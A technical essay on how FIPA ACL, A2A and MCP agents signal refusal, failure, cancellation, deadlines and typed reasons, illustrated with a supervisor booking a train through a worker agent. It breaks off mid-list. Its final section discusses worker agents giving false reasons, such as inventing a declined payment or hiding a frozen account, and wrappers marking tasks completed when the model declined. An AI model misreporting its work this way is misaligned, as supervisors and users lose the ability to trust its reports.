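In this pattern, a worker agent sends `refuse` before doing any work and `failure` after accepting the job. But the supervisor can't infer much from a missing `agree`, because the worker may skip it if the action can finish before the supervisor's reply deadline. The first reply to a request can therefore be `failure`, even when a seat is already on hold.

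Either agent can send `not-understood` at any point. An earlier version of FIPA's pattern showed it only as a possible first reply, beside `refuse` and `agree`. Under the current rule, it may end the whole exchange, which may cancel any commitments the agents have made.

This rule can leave a supervisor unsure whether to expect a ticket. Suppose the worker agent has agreed to book the train, and the supervisor then sends `cancel`. Agents are only required to implement `not-understood`, so a worker with no code for `cancel` might send `not-understood` in reply. According to FIPA's message library, this reply indicates that the `cancel` had no effect, so the booking should go ahead. But under the Request protocol, the exchange may be over and the worker may no longer be committed to the booking.

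### When an agent refuses after agreeing

A supervisor can use `request-when` to ask a worker agent to act once a condition holds, such as "book the train as soon as the fare falls below €100". Suppose the worker agrees on Monday but loses its contract with the railway on Wednesday, before the fare has dropped.

FIPA has two rules for this case, in documents that both became standards on 3 December 2002. In the message library, FIPA tells an agent to send `refuse` if it can no longer honour its commitment. In the interaction protocol for `request-when`, FIPA tells an agent to send `failure` if it can no longer perform the action.

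Both messages would be true under the formal definitions, so the definitions don't determine which one to send. The booking was feasible and intended until Wednesday, as `failure` requires, and now it is neither, as `refuse` requires. The library's rule has the advantage of reserving `failure` for bookings the agent attempted. But code written for the ordinary Request protocol may not handle a `refuse` after an `agree`, and could discard it as a stray message. A supervisor should accept either label and stop relying on the agent.

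### The states of an A2A or MCP task

The rejected state alone doesn't show whether an A2A agent had begun work. A supervisor that receives updates over an open connection can sometimes tell, because Google requires agents to deliver them in order. It might see the task go from submitted to working to rejected. A supervisor that waits for the call to return receives only the latest state.

Even the full sequence of states is weak evidence of what the agent has done. The agent may already have put a seat on hold while the task is marked submitted, or may only be reading the request when the task is marked working. In the software kit described in Coding-Crashkurse's *Task Lifecycle*, a paused task returns to the submitted state and rejoins the queue when the supervisor answers.

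Leaving aside A2A's unspecified placeholder, the two protocols divide their states as follows:

| Kind of state | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to start | Submitted | None; a task typically starts as working |
| In progress | Working | Working |
| Interrupted | Input-required, auth-required | Input_required |
| Terminal, successful | Completed | Completed, which also covers results marked `isError` |
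| Terminal, with an error | Failed | Failed, for protocol errors only |
| Terminal, called off | Canceled | Cancelled |
| Terminal, declined | Rejected | None |

Some services merge these states before the supervisor receives them. Corti, which offers an A2A service, reports rejected and auth-required tasks accurately to clients that use JSON-RPC, but clients that use its REST interface receive failed for both, with a descriptive status message. Merging rejected with failed loses some information, but both states are terminal. Reporting auth-required as failed is worse because it makes a paused task look as if it has ended.

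### A terminal task cannot be reopened

Suppose the worker agent rejects the booking because the cheapest ticket costs €130, and the traveller then agrees to pay that much. The supervisor can't raise the limit on the rejected task. A2A's *Life of a Task* explains that the supervisor has to send a new message with the same context identifier, and can list the old task in the `referenceTaskIds` field. The worker should use the old task to understand the new request, but A2A doesn't require it to keep the fare or seat it had found.

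According to the guide, this rule lets clients rely on a finished task's record, gives each new request its own record, and means developers don't have to decide whether to restart an old task or create another. The rule also lets a supervisor act on a reported failure and try something else, because the failed task can't later become completed.

The drawback is that the worker agent can't correct a mistake. For example, it might lose its connection to the bank, mark the task as failed, and learn ten minutes later that the payment went through. The task would stay failed even though the traveller had a ticket. An agent that is unsure whether a payment went through should therefore leave the task marked as working until it has checked with the bank.

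### FIPA's `cancel` reports a change of mind

A supervisor that no longer wants the booking can send `cancel`. In the notation used earlier, with `i` now the supervisor and `j` the worker agent, FIPA defines it as:

```
cancel (i, j, a)  ≡  disconfirm (i, j, I_i Done (a))
```

By sending `cancel`, the supervisor tells the worker agent that it no longer intends the booking to happen. FIPA distinguishes this from wanting the agent to stop. To stop the booking, the supervisor should send a `request` to stop, which the worker agent is free to ignore. FIPA still recommends `cancel` for ending standing requests, such as price alerts, but admits that its formal definition of `cancel` may not capture this use.

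In the Request protocol, `cancel` has a stronger meaning. It means that the supervisor is no longer interested in continuing the exchange, which should end in a way both agents accept. The worker agent answers with `inform` if the exchange is over, or `failure` if the cancellation didn't work.

These answers have the same conversation identifier as the booking, so the supervisor can mistake a message about the booking for an answer to its `cancel`. Suppose the worker agent sends `inform` to report that it has bought the ticket, just as the supervisor sends `cancel`. The supervisor receives the `inform` soon after cancelling and could easily take it as confirmation that the booking has stopped. It should check which action the content describes, or which message the reply answers.

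Older agents may reply with `refuse` when asked to cancel a finished action, as FIPA expected in most such cases under an earlier definition of `cancel`. A supervisor that received this reply might conclude that there was no ticket, when the agent meant that it was too late to cancel.

### Cancelling in A2A and MCP

An A2A worker agent must try to cancel a task when the supervisor asks, but the attempt may fail. The agent returns the updated task, or a `TaskNotCancelableError` if it can't cancel the task in its current state. This error often means that the task has already ended, so the supervisor should fetch the task to see whether it produced a ticket.

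The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate cancellation methods for direct calls and tasks. To cancel a direct call over HTTP, the supervisor closes the connection on which it is waiting for the answer. The server must treat any disconnection by the client as a cancellation, so a network fault can cancel a booking that everyone still wants. In A2A, by contrast, closing a connection for updates has no effect on the task.

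A local MCP server has no such connection to close, so the supervisor sends it a cancellation message. Revision 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol advises the receiver to stop work, free its resources and send no response to the original request. The supervisor therefore gets no confirmation that the server stopped in time.

The cancellation message can even arrive before the request. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby developer kit describes this problem in the kit's HTTP client, which sends the two messages over separate connections. If the cancellation arrives first, the server may ignore it because it has no record of the request. The kit reports the call as cancelled regardless, so the supervisor could record a cancellation while the server goes on to book the train.

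For an MCP task, the supervisor calls `tasks/cancel`. Revision 2025-11-25 returned the final state of the task in reply. In the current extension, the server returns only an empty acknowledgement, and decides for itself whether and when to stop. Model Context Protocol calls this kind of cancellation cooperative. It could go as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The booking tool starts task `t-83` |
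| 12:00:30 | The server sends the charge to the bank |
| 12:00:40 | The supervisor calls `tasks/cancel`, and the server acknowledges it |
| 12:00:45 | The bank approves the charge |
| 12:00:50 | The server issues the ticket and marks the task as completed |

The extension allows the supervisor to delete everything it stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. That is fine for a timetable search, but here the supervisor would never discover the ticket. If a task costs money, the supervisor should keep checking it until it reaches a terminal state.

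A cancelled task may also leave effects in place, such as a hold on a seat. In A2A and MCP, the cancelled state means only that the task or request was cancelled before completion. FIPA's Request protocol does not cover the effects of cancelling an action. If the supervisor needs the seat released, it should ask for that explicitly.

### Deadlines and expiry

In FIPA, a supervisor can include a `reply-by` time in its message, which is the latest time by which it would like to receive the next message in the exchange. That message may be an `agree`, so a worker agent can meet the deadline by agreeing at once and then take a week to book the train. FIPA does not define what a missed deadline means in the Request protocol, but in the Contract Net protocol, which is used to collect bids, late bids are automatically rejected.

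Silence after a `request-when` is even harder to interpret. FIPA doesn't specify how often the worker agent must check the condition, or how soon it must act once the condition holds. A worker agent that has been silent for a month may be waiting for the fare to drop, may have missed the drop, or may have crashed.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the sender of any request should set a time limit. If no response arrives in time, the sender should cancel the request and stop waiting. It may restart the timer whenever the server reports progress, but should still enforce a maximum wait. Otherwise, a server that kept reporting progress without finishing could keep the sender waiting forever.

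The field `ttlMs` gives an MCP task's time to live, a separate limit measured in milliseconds from the task's creation. If a server creates a task at noon with a `ttlMs` of 3,600,000, the task expires at one o'clock. A value of `null` means there is no limit. The server can change the value while the task is running, so the supervisor should read it again at each check.

A server may mark an expired task as failed and then delete it. The rule doesn't exempt tasks that have already completed, though the designers probably had unfinished tasks in mind. To be safe, a supervisor should collect a task's result before the task expires.

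Once the server has deleted the task, it answers `tasks/get` with the same error code it uses for a task that never existed. The server must not issue an identifier until it has stored the task, so an error for a genuine identifier usually means that the task record is gone, though the ticket may still exist. A2A's `TaskNotFoundError` is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to a task that the agent completed and then deleted.

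In A2A, the standard message for sending a task has no deadline field, and the task record has no time-to-live field. A healthy worker agent may therefore be silent for an hour unless the supervisor asks for the call to return immediately.

### The worker agent stops answering

Suppose the supervisor sends the booking request at noon, waits for 60 seconds and receives nothing. Several things could have happened:

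| What happened | Situation at 12:01 |
|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No work has begun |
| The worker agent reserved a seat and crashed | A seat is on hold, with no ticket |
| The bank is slow and will approve the charge at 12:01:30 | The traveller will soon have a ticket |
| The worker agent bought the ticket, but its reply got lost | The traveller already has a ticket |

The supervisor can't tell these cases apart, and in particular can't tell a dead worker agent from a slow one:

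1. The supervisor has only its clock and the messages it has received to go on.
2. At 12:01, the clock shows the same time in every case, and no message has arrived.
3. So any rule that the supervisor follows must lead to the same decision in every case.
4. If it gives up, it makes a mistake when the worker agent is slow. If it keeps waiting, it makes a mistake when the worker agent is dead.

With a longer limit, the supervisor gives up on fewer slow agents, but the same problem still arises if, for example, the limit is five minutes and the bank takes six.

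A supervisor can conclude from silence that something has broken if it knows the longest time that a working agent and the network can take. If the agent always answers within 30 seconds and the network delivers every message within five, silence after 40 seconds means there is a fault. It still doesn't show whether the agent bought the ticket before the fault. An agent that has to wait for a bank or a person can rarely promise such a limit.

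### What a task record adds

A supervisor with a task identifier can ask about the booking instead of waiting for news. If the answer is "working", the server that stores the task's record is running. But the program that books the train may be separate, and if it crashes, the record could stay at "working" until it expires. MCP records the time of a task's last update in the `lastUpdatedAt` field. If that time hasn't changed for ten minutes, the supervisor still can't tell whether the program has crashed or is waiting for the bank.

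In A2A, the worker agent creates the task identifier, so if the connection drops before the first reply, the supervisor has no identifier to ask about. The supervisor can list the tasks updated since noon and look for the booking. If the list is empty, the request may still be on its way.

Supervisors that rely on notifications also need to check the task's status. An A2A worker agent must try at least once to deliver each update to the registered web address, but may stop after repeated failures. If the supervisor's server was down at the time, the booking could have finished long ago without the supervisor being notified.

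### When the platform reports an unreachable agent

The software that delivers messages can sometimes reply when the receiving agent can't. JADE, a Java framework for building FIPA agents, can send the supervisor a `failure` when the receiving agent doesn't exist. This message comes from the platform's management agent, so the supervisor must check the sender as well as the label. A `failure` from the worker agent is about the booking, which may have left a seat on hold. A `failure` from the platform is about delivering the request, which the supervisor can safely send elsewhere if it never reached the worker agent.

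This only helps if the platform detects that delivery failed. If the worker agent received the request and crashed a second later, the platform delivered the message and has no failure to report.

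## How the reason is carried

A refusal or failure can have the same label whether the account is empty, the trains are full or the traveller's employer forbids the trip, so the supervisor needs the accompanying reason to tell these cases apart. Messages in FIPA ACL, A2A and MCP can all include a reason, but only FIPA requires one with every refusal and failure. None of the three has a general list of reasons that a program could branch on.

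| Reply | Where the reason goes | Is it required? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQML `sorry`, 1993 draft | A comment field | No | Free text |
| KQML `sorry`, 1997 proposal | Nowhere | No | None |
| FIPA `refuse` or `failure` | The second element of the content | Yes, but it can be `true` | A logical statement |
| A2A rejected or failed task | The status message | No | Text, files or structured data |
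| A2A protocol error | The error object | Yes | A code and a text, with optional typed details |
| MCP tool error | The tool's result | No | Usually text |
| MCP failed task | The `error` field, and optionally `statusMessage` | Yes | A code and a text |

### FIPA's reason is a logical statement

FIPA treats a reason such as `(insufficient-funds ac12345)` as a statement that can be true or false, so a supervisor can store it with its other beliefs and reuse it. For example, the supervisor can check the balance before another agent uses the same account to buy something.

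The reason given for a refusal may be only `true`, or have no causal link to the refusal. The same applies to FIPA's `reject-proposal`, the message for turning down an offer. FIPA explains that the agent doesn't want the offered action "because of" the reason, but the formula only joins the two with "and". In FIPA's example, an agent rejects an offer to sell plums at 50 with the reason `(price-too-high 50)`. The seller learns that 50 is too much, but not what the buyer would pay.

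Both agents also have to recognize the term `price-too-high`. FIPA lets the designers of each vocabulary choose such terms, so one booking agent might send `insufficient-funds` where another sends `balance-below-fare`. A supervisor that recognizes only the first term can't act on the second.

### FIPA's list of reasons for agent management

FIPA did write a list of reasons for one field. Its Agent Management specification covers the services that run an agent platform, such as the directory where agents advertise what they do. An agent can ask the directory to add, change or delete an entry. In the version of October 2001, FIPA defines 15 reasons why such a request might not succeed:

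| Reply | Reasons |
|---|---|
| `not-understood` | `unsupported-act`, `unexpected-act`, `unsupported-value`, `unrecognised-value` |
| `refuse` | `unauthorised`, `unsupported-function`, `missing-argument`, `unexpected-argument`, `unexpected-argument-count`, `missing-parameter`, `unexpected-parameter`, `unrecognised-parameter-value` |
| `failure` | `already-registered`, `not-registered`, `internal-error` |

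Many of these reasons include a detail that helps the requester. For example, `missing-argument` comes with the name of the argument, so the requester can add it and try again. `unauthorised` has no such detail. In one of FIPA's sample dialogues, an agent called dummy tries to change another agent's directory entry, and the directory refuses with `(unauthorised)`. The reply indicates that dummy lacks the right to make the change, but not who has it.

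The rules for choosing a reply also imply an order of checks. The directory checks whether it understands the type of message, then whether it supports the action, then whether the requester is authorised, and then whether the request is well formed. If the request passes all four checks, the directory agrees and reports any later problem as a `failure`. A reason therefore also indicates which checks the request passed. An agent that receives `missing-argument` can infer that it is authorised, while an unauthorised agent doesn't find out whether its arguments were correct.

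These management rules differ from FIPA's general message library on when an agent should send `refuse` rather than `not-understood`. If a request contains a price limit in an unfamiliar format, the library's description seems to call for `not-understood`. Under the management rules, the agent sends `refuse` with `unrecognised-parameter-value`, because it has understood the message but can't recognise one value in the request.

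The list applies only to the vocabulary named `FIPA-Agent-Management`. A reason like `missing-argument` would suit almost any task, but the designers of a travel vocabulary would have to define it again, and they might choose a different name. They would also need to add reasons for problems outside the software, such as a full train or a declined card.

### A2A explains a malformed request better than a refusal

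The optional status message on a rejected A2A task can contain text, files or structured data, but it does not have to include a reason.

A2A is much stricter about protocol errors. Google requires a machine-readable code and a readable description, and allows a list of typed details. In one example, a supervisor sends an empty message. The server returns the code for invalid parameters and reports in a detail that the field `message.parts` needs at least one part. After an authorisation error, servers should also indicate which permission is missing.

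So a supervisor may get a precise explanation for an empty message but none for a rejected booking, presumably because A2A's designers know every way the protocol's own operations can go wrong, whereas the reasons for rejecting a task depend on the task.

### Can the reason get lost?

Google's A2A specification forbids clients to rely on messages to deliver critical information. A supervisor that loses its connection may miss status messages, and the worker agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history.

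A supervisor that fetches a rejected task will probably find the explanation for the rejection, although the specification doesn't guarantee this. The task record includes the current status and its message, and no later status should replace the explanation because a rejected task can't change state.

Messages attached to earlier statuses are easier to lose. Suppose the worker agent attaches "Seat 41 held until 12:20" to a working status, then marks the task as failed with the message "Payment declined". The second status replaces the first. If the worker agent didn't keep the first message in the history, a supervisor that was offline when it was sent will never receive it.

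The worker agent can avoid this by putting important facts in the task's own `metadata` field or in an artifact, which is A2A's term for something a task produces. Both are part of the task record, but when a supervisor lists its tasks, the list omits artifacts unless the supervisor asks for them.

A typed reason can still be lost. The cluster software Apache Mesos can attach a typed reason and a readable message to a task's status. But according to Apache, Mesos stores and resends only the latest update for each state, so the program that scheduled the task may never receive the reason supplied by the program running it.

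### MCP puts most reasons in text

A tool server that declines a booking usually gives the reason in the text of a tool error. If the call created a task, the server can also set the optional string `statusMessage`. The Tasks extension suggests using it for the reason a task was cancelled or for details of a failure.

The code in a failed task's JSON-RPC error may be too general to help. In the extension's rate-limit example, the code is `-32603` (internal error), so a program has to read the text to find out that it should wait.

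Developer kits can remove error codes that a developer has supplied. According to Model Context Protocol, the official TypeScript kit converts everything a tool's code throws, with one exception, into a tool error (a result marked `isError`). This includes protocol errors that the developer threw on purpose. A proposed change to the Python kit, *fix: propagate McpError from tool handlers as JSON-RPC error*, would send such errors to the client as protocol errors, because a similar conversion there discards the code and clients have to parse the message to tell errors apart. If the Python kit adopts this change and the TypeScript kit keeps its rule, a supervisor could receive the same error in two forms, depending on the server's programming language.

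An MCP tool can return a typed reason as structured data alongside its text. But in April 2026 the TypeScript client still checked this data against the tool's published format for successful results, even when the result was an error. A tool that returned a code and a message in its own error format could trigger the error "Structured content does not match the tool's output schema". bokelley (2026) submitted a fix that skips the check for errors. Without it, a supervisor could receive an error about the format instead of the reason for the refusal.

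### The same refusal in free text and in typed form

Suppose the supervisor has set a price limit of €120, but the traveller's employer allows only €100 for this route. The cheapest seat costs €104. An A2A worker agent that enforces the employer's policy could reject the task with this message:

> Sorry, I can't book this one. The fare is 104 euros, which is over the limit.

The supervisor could easily misunderstand this. It set the limit at €120, so it might resend the request, assuming the worker agent had misread it. It might also try a competitor that enforces the same policy.

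With an A2A extension, the worker agent can send the same sentence together with a typed reason:

```json
{ "task": {
    "id": "t-91",
    "contextId": "c-9",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-7",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [ { "text":
          "Sorry, I can't book this one. The fare is 104 euros, which is over the limit." } ],
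        "extensions": [ "https://travel.example/reasons/v1" ],
        "metadata": {
          "https://travel.example/reasons/v1": {
            "reason": "FARE_ABOVE_POLICY_LIMIT",
            "policyOwner": "employer",
            "fare": 104,
            "policyLimit": 100,
            "currency": "EUR" } } } } } }
```

The supervisor's code can now identify the limit as the employer's. It can look for a fare under €100 or ask the employer for an exception, and it doesn't need to send the same request to other agents.

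An extension is an addition to A2A identified by a web address. The worker agent lists the address in its public description, and the supervisor asks for the extension when it sends a request. The address also identifies the vocabulary the codes come from, and the designers must choose a new one if they make an incompatible change. The worker agent shouldn't mark this extension as required, because it would then have to turn away supervisors that don't support it but can still read the sentence.

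Two developers who know each other could put the same fields in a structured part of the message instead of using an extension. This is simpler, but a third developer's supervisor could not look up what `policyOwner` means.

In FIPA ACL, the typed version of the refusal needs no addition to the protocol:

```
(refuse
  :sender worker  :receiver supervisor
  :in-reply-to order-91
  :ontology travel-reasons
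  :content "((action worker (book-train Munich 120 P-17))
             (fare-above-policy-limit employer 104 100))")
```

The `:ontology` field serves the same purpose as A2A's web address. An MCP tool server could put the same facts in its structured data and mark the result with `isError`, as long as the client doesn't reject them.

### Proposals for standard reasons in agent protocols

If every team invents its own reason codes, supervisors will have to handle each worker agent's codes separately, a problem Chopra and Singh warned about for private conventions in general. Several developers have suggested common fields for MCP. The missing fields listed in *mcp extension proposals* include an error category, a retry delay, a suggestion, and whether the user can do anything about the problem.

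Some frameworks already add fields like these. protomcp's *Error Handling* tells developers to return a code, a message, a suggestion and a `retryable` flag. If a tool can't find a file, for example, it returns `NOT_FOUND`, marks the error as not retryable and suggests checking the path. This works well for supervisors that recognize protomcp's fields, but MCP doesn't require any supervisor to recognize them.

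The most detailed design comes from a paper that Vaughan (2026), in *The MCP Failure Gap*, describes. Its error object has these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | What it gives the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| `code` | `argument.type` | The kind of problem |
| `target` | The parameter `/path/to/repo` | The part of the request at fault |
| `policy` | `fix-argument` | The recommended next step |
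| `retry` | Not with the same request | Whether to repeat the call unchanged |
| `sideEffects` | `none` | Whether the call changed anything |
| `text` | "Expected string at /path/to/repo, got integer" | An explanation for a person or a model |

The prototype in *MCP Error Actionability* (Vaughan, 2026) chose the right response in all 21 of its test scenarios from the structured fields alone, without calling a language model. The scenarios were controlled, and Vaughan reports that the prototype handled them "as designed". The result shows that ordinary code can choose a sensible next step if the server fills in the fields correctly, but not how often real servers would do so. Vaughan notes that the prototype is not a proposed amendment to MCP.

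A supervisor can use typed reasons before MCP adopts a standard. Vaughan suggests doing this in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which lets developers add code that inspects or replaces a tool's result before the model receives it. That code can read typed fields if the server supplies them and the text if it doesn't.

Outside MCP, *AGTP* (Hood, 2026) proposes an agent protocol with numbered status codes in the style of HTTP. The June 2026 version is an individual's draft, not an internet standard. The draft adds codes 405 (Method Not Allowed), 459 (Method Violation) and 460 (Endpoint Violation). Judging by their names, these codes concern how the caller used the service, so a worker agent that found every train full would need a different one.

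### How other systems give reasons a type

A2A borrows its typed error details from `google.rpc`, Google's conventions for errors in remote calls. One of these types, `ErrorInfo`, has a `reason`, a `domain` and extra values. For example, when a supervisor asks for a task that doesn't exist, the reason is `TASK_NOT_FOUND`, the domain is `a2a-protocol.org`, and the extra values include the task's identifier.

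The domain identifies who defined the reason, because `LIMIT_EXCEEDED` could mean different things to a bank and a railway. A Rust library documented on docs.rs uses A2A's domain for the errors it generates. The developer of a booking agent could put an `ErrorInfo` object with their company's domain in the message of a rejected task. A2A allows this, but recommends `ErrorInfo` only for protocol errors.

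RFC 9457 is an internet standard for describing problems in HTTP responses. It identifies the type of problem by a web address and lets developers add their own fields. In an A2A example that uses this format, a client asks for version 0.5 of the protocol. The server's answer includes an address for "version not supported" and the list `supportedVersions`, which contains only 0.3, so the client receives both the reason for the error and the version to request instead.

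`google.rpc`, RFC 9457 and FIPA all provide a form for reasons, but the people who work in each field define the vocabulary, such as the reasons for rejecting a train booking.

HL7's health-data standard FHIR shows what such a vocabulary can look like. A FHIR task, such as a laboratory test that one system asks another to carry out, has a status and a separate field, `statusReason`, for the reason behind it. The ballot draft for release 6 lists codes such as `missing`, `misidentified` and `equipment-issue`. If a laboratory reports `equipment-issue`, the clinic could try another laboratory, whereas `missing` suggests that it should first supply whatever is absent. The code doesn't identify the missing item, so it is less helpful in that respect than FIPA's `missing-argument`.

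FHIR's statuses are also more precise, so the reason needs to include less. HL7's Australian draft for diagnostic orders uses "rejected" only if the performer decides against the task before doing anything, and "failed" if it attempted the task but an error prevented completion. A2A's rejected state can come after work has begun, so an A2A worker agent may need to explain in its message what it has done as well as why it stopped.

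A short list of reasons is easier to agree on in health care because laboratories everywhere have the same problems, such as lost samples and broken machines. A2A and MCP are for any kind of work, so a single list would have to be very general or very long. A few broad categories for everyone, with detailed codes for each field, would probably work better.

### A full reason can reveal secrets

One objection to giving full reasons is that they can reveal information the supervisor has no right to know. To avoid this, under A2A's rules, servers shouldn't distinguish between a task that doesn't exist and one the client isn't allowed to see.

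The reason an agent gives can also reveal which accounts exist. Suppose a stranger sends booking requests that charge accounts P-01, P-02, P-03 and so on. If the worker agent answers some with `UNKNOWN_ACCOUNT` and others with `UNAUTHORISED`, the stranger soon has a list of the accounts that exist. The agent can prevent this by giving the same answer in both cases, but then an honest supervisor that types P-71 instead of P-17 could spend a day seeking approval for an account that doesn't exist.

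A worker agent can often withhold the cause and still give useful advice. If an account is frozen because of a fraud investigation, the agent could reply that the same request will not succeed and that the supervisor should contact the account's owner. The `retry` and `policy` fields in the design Vaughan describes could carry this advice. The agent can also give different supervisors different answers. A2A servers must authenticate every request, so the agent could tell the owner about the investigation and give everyone else a general code.

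Free text is no safer than a code. A company's security team can review 15 codes before anyone uses them, but it can't review every sentence that a language model might write, and a model trained to be helpful could mention the investigation. A list of codes can also include one for "reason withheld". This would be clearer than FIPA's `true`, which doesn't distinguish a reason withheld deliberately from one the developer neglected to supply.

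### Codes go out of date

No list can cover every reason. FIPA's 2001 list has no entry for a rate limit or a spending cap, both of which a modern tool server may need to report. Codes can be added later, but older supervisors won't recognise them.

Designers can make unrecognized codes less of a problem by pairing each specific code with a broad category. HTTP does this with the first digit of its status codes, so a client that doesn't recognize code 459 can still treat it as a problem with the request. A booking agent could likewise put `FARE_ABOVE_POLICY_LIMIT` in the category "policy". An older supervisor could then at least infer that waiting ten minutes is unlikely to help, and it could pass the accompanying text to a person or a model.

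### Can't a language model just read the explanation?

Codes may seem unnecessary if the supervisor is built around a language model. In revision 2025-11-25, Model Context Protocol adopted a proposal by fredericbarthelet to report invalid arguments as tool errors. The proposal relied on models reading the explanation. According to the version on the protocol's site, modern models "excel at understanding and responding to error messages" and should need fewer attempts.

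This is convincing for a date in the past, which the model can correct. A supervisor has a harder decision when it must choose between waiting, asking for permission and using another agent. Vaughan warns that with text alone, the choice depends on which model reads the text, and a misreading can lead to the same failing request again. A billing system or a retry loop might not include a model to interpret the text.

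A model also can't recover information that the text leaves out. In the rejected booking, the sentence about "the limit" doesn't say whose limit it was, so any reader would have to guess. If the format had required `policyOwner`, the worker agent would have had to fill it in. The worker agent can include both a sentence for a model and fields for ordinary code in one reply.

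## Whether the message can be believed

A worker agent can send a refusal with a precise, typed reason that isn't true. It may report that a train is full when it isn't, either because the agent's operator would rather serve another customer or because the agent looked up the wrong date. The supervisor receives the same well-formed message in both cases.

FIPA defines `refuse` and `failure` by what the sender believes and intends, which no other agent can observe. A rival approach defines them by the public commitments they create or cancel, so a supervisor can check more of their meaning. In agents built on language models, the code that labels the task may do so without checking what the model wrote. Judging by the code and documentation of several A2A development kits, a task can be marked as completed even when the model has declined to make the booking.

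### What FIPA leaves to trust

A supervisor that receives `failure` may conclude that the worker agent believes the content and wants the supervisor to believe it too. According to FIPA, whether the supervisor accepts the content depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". An agent that misread the bank's answer is sincere but unreliable, and might correct itself if the supervisor asked it to check. An agent that invented a declined payment to get out of the job would probably repeat the claim.

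FIPA's definitions cover only sincere senders, but a booking service could easily meet an insincere one. For example, a worker agent might hide a fraud investigation by giving "insufficient funds" as its reason when the account is actually frozen. The definitions make that message incorrect but give the supervisor no way to detect that it is false. A customer also cannot test an agent before relying on it, because FIPA left conformance testing for further work.

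### The objection to meanings based on belief

Munindar Singh criticised this approach in 1998, and Chopra and Singh illustrate the problem with a late shipment. A merchant tells a customer that the goods will arrive on Wednesday, and they don't. The merchant may have believed it, lied, or been unsure and said it to close the sale. All three explanations fit the message and the outcome, so the customer can't tell whether the merchant used `inform` correctly without auditing the merchant's databases.

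A supervisor faces the same difficulty with a `failure` message. FIPA's definition requires that the worker agent intended at some point to make the booking. But an agent that tried hard and one that never meant to try could send identical messages and leave the traveller without a ticket.

Chopra and Singh allow an exception when one developer writes all the agents and can make sure that each sends `failure` only in the right circumstances. They consider such a system of very limited value because it is logically centralised. That seems too harsh for a company that runs its own supervisor and worker agents, although its developers could also just agree on what each label means.

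FIPA's logic also assumes that agents are never wrong about their own attitudes, so an agent intends something exactly when it believes that it does. This assumption is harmless for a simple program whose "intention" is a branch in its code. But in an agent built on a language model, the model may write the explanation while separate code runs the tools. If the code times out and the model then writes "The railway has no seats left", the explanation is false, even though no part of the agent intended to deceive anyone. It is also hard to identify what "the agent" believed.

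Chopra and Singh dismiss FIPA's formal semantics as "a veneer of rigor" that multiagent systems never use. The definitions can still help a developer choose between `refuse` and `failure`, but they don't let anyone else check that choice.

### Refusal and failure as changes to a commitment

*A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions*, by Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti, redefines much of FIPA's library in terms of commitments. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor to whom the debtor owes something, a content and a state. Sending a message changes the commitment, much as signing a contract changes someone's legal position whatever they privately think.

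For the train booking, the messages have these effects:

| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | Supervisor | Creates an "unset" commitment for the worker agent to book the train |
| `agree` | Worker agent | Makes that commitment "pending", so the worker agent now owes the booking |
| `refuse` | Worker agent | Cancels the unset commitment |
| `failure` | Worker agent | Commits the worker agent to the truth of its report |
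| `cancel` | Supervisor | Cancels the unset or pending commitment |

A pending commitment becomes fulfilled if its content turns out to be true and violated if it turns out to be false. (The printed formula for `request` makes the sender the debtor, but this must be a slip, because the text explains that the receiver owes the action.)

In this version, an agent that sends `refuse` makes no claim about whether the booking is feasible, so one that is able but unwilling can send it honestly. Fornara and colleagues couldn't have kept FIPA's definition, which relies on `disconfirm`, an act they leave out because it depends on what the receiver believes. But their `refuse` has no place for a reason, so the supervisor learns only that the worker agent has not taken on the job.

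A worker agent can refuse only before it agrees. Afterwards, only the supervisor can cancel the commitment, and a `refuse` from the worker has no effect. FIPA's documents disagree about whether an agent that loses its railway contract after agreeing should send `refuse` or `failure`. Under the commitment rules, neither message would release the agent from the booking.

A `failure` message commits the worker agent to two statements, that it has not done the action and that the stated cause is true. The message doesn't cancel the original commitment. If the agent promised a ticket by one o'clock and there is no ticket by then, it has violated that commitment even if its report is honest. If it also gives a false cause, it has violated its commitment to the truth of that cause as well.

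Chopra and Singh's version is more lenient because the debtor may cancel its own commitment. To protect the creditor, the debtor can promise compensation in advance, such as a discount on the next purchase. A booking agent could promise €20 if it drops a job, and the supervisor could claim the money without having to work out why.

### What commitments let a supervisor check

Suppose the supervisor asks at noon for a ticket by one o'clock, and the worker agent agrees. At 12:40 the worker sends `failure` and says that the bank declined the payment. The supervisor's own log shows that the worker had agreed to get a ticket. The railway can confirm that there is no ticket, and the account's owner can ask the bank whether it declined a payment. If it did not, the worker's report is false, and the supervisor can show this without knowing what the worker believed.

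The supervisor still can't establish that the declined payment caused the failure. As with FIPA's formula, a true but irrelevant cause passes the test. The supervisor also can't tell whether the worker could have paid another way. It doesn't see the messages between the worker and the bank, so it needs the bank's cooperation even to check that the payment was declined.

A bare refusal leaves even less to check, because it makes no claim about the world and so can't be false. If the worker agent adds a separate `inform` that it has no booking tool, the supervisor might disprove this by catching the agent booking a train for someone else, but the supervisor can't confirm the claim from outside.

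Commitments also need supporting institutions. Fornara and colleagues rely on the message system to guarantee that each message came from its named sender. Someone has to impose consequences for breaking a commitment. In Chopra and Singh's example, eBay suspends a bidder who doesn't pay. In 2011, developing algorithms to verify compliance from the messages an agent can observe was still on Chopra and Singh's list of research challenges.

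Such an institution can also give silence a meaning. Fornara and colleagues add rules, called norms, that create commitments when an event occurs. In their example, once an auction's start time arrives and at least two participants are present, the auctioneer must open the auction within a set period. A booking platform could similarly require every worker agent to answer within ten minutes. A silent worker would be in breach, although the supervisor still wouldn't know whether the worker had bought a ticket.

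A2A has no commitments of this kind, and its definitions mix the two approaches. Whether a task counts as rejected depends on the agent's decision, which is as private as a FIPA belief. But Google Cloud defines a completed task as one that "has finished successfully", which a supervisor can often check.

### Who sets the state when the worker is a language model

In A2A, the worker agent always determines the task's status, according to Pydantic's *fasta2a*, the reference for a library that runs A2A servers. If the agent is built on a language model, ordinary code around the model, often called a wrapper, may determine the status.

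Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts a copy of the A2A wrapper for Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents in Python. The wrapper handles a task as follows:

1. It marks the task as working and runs the agent.
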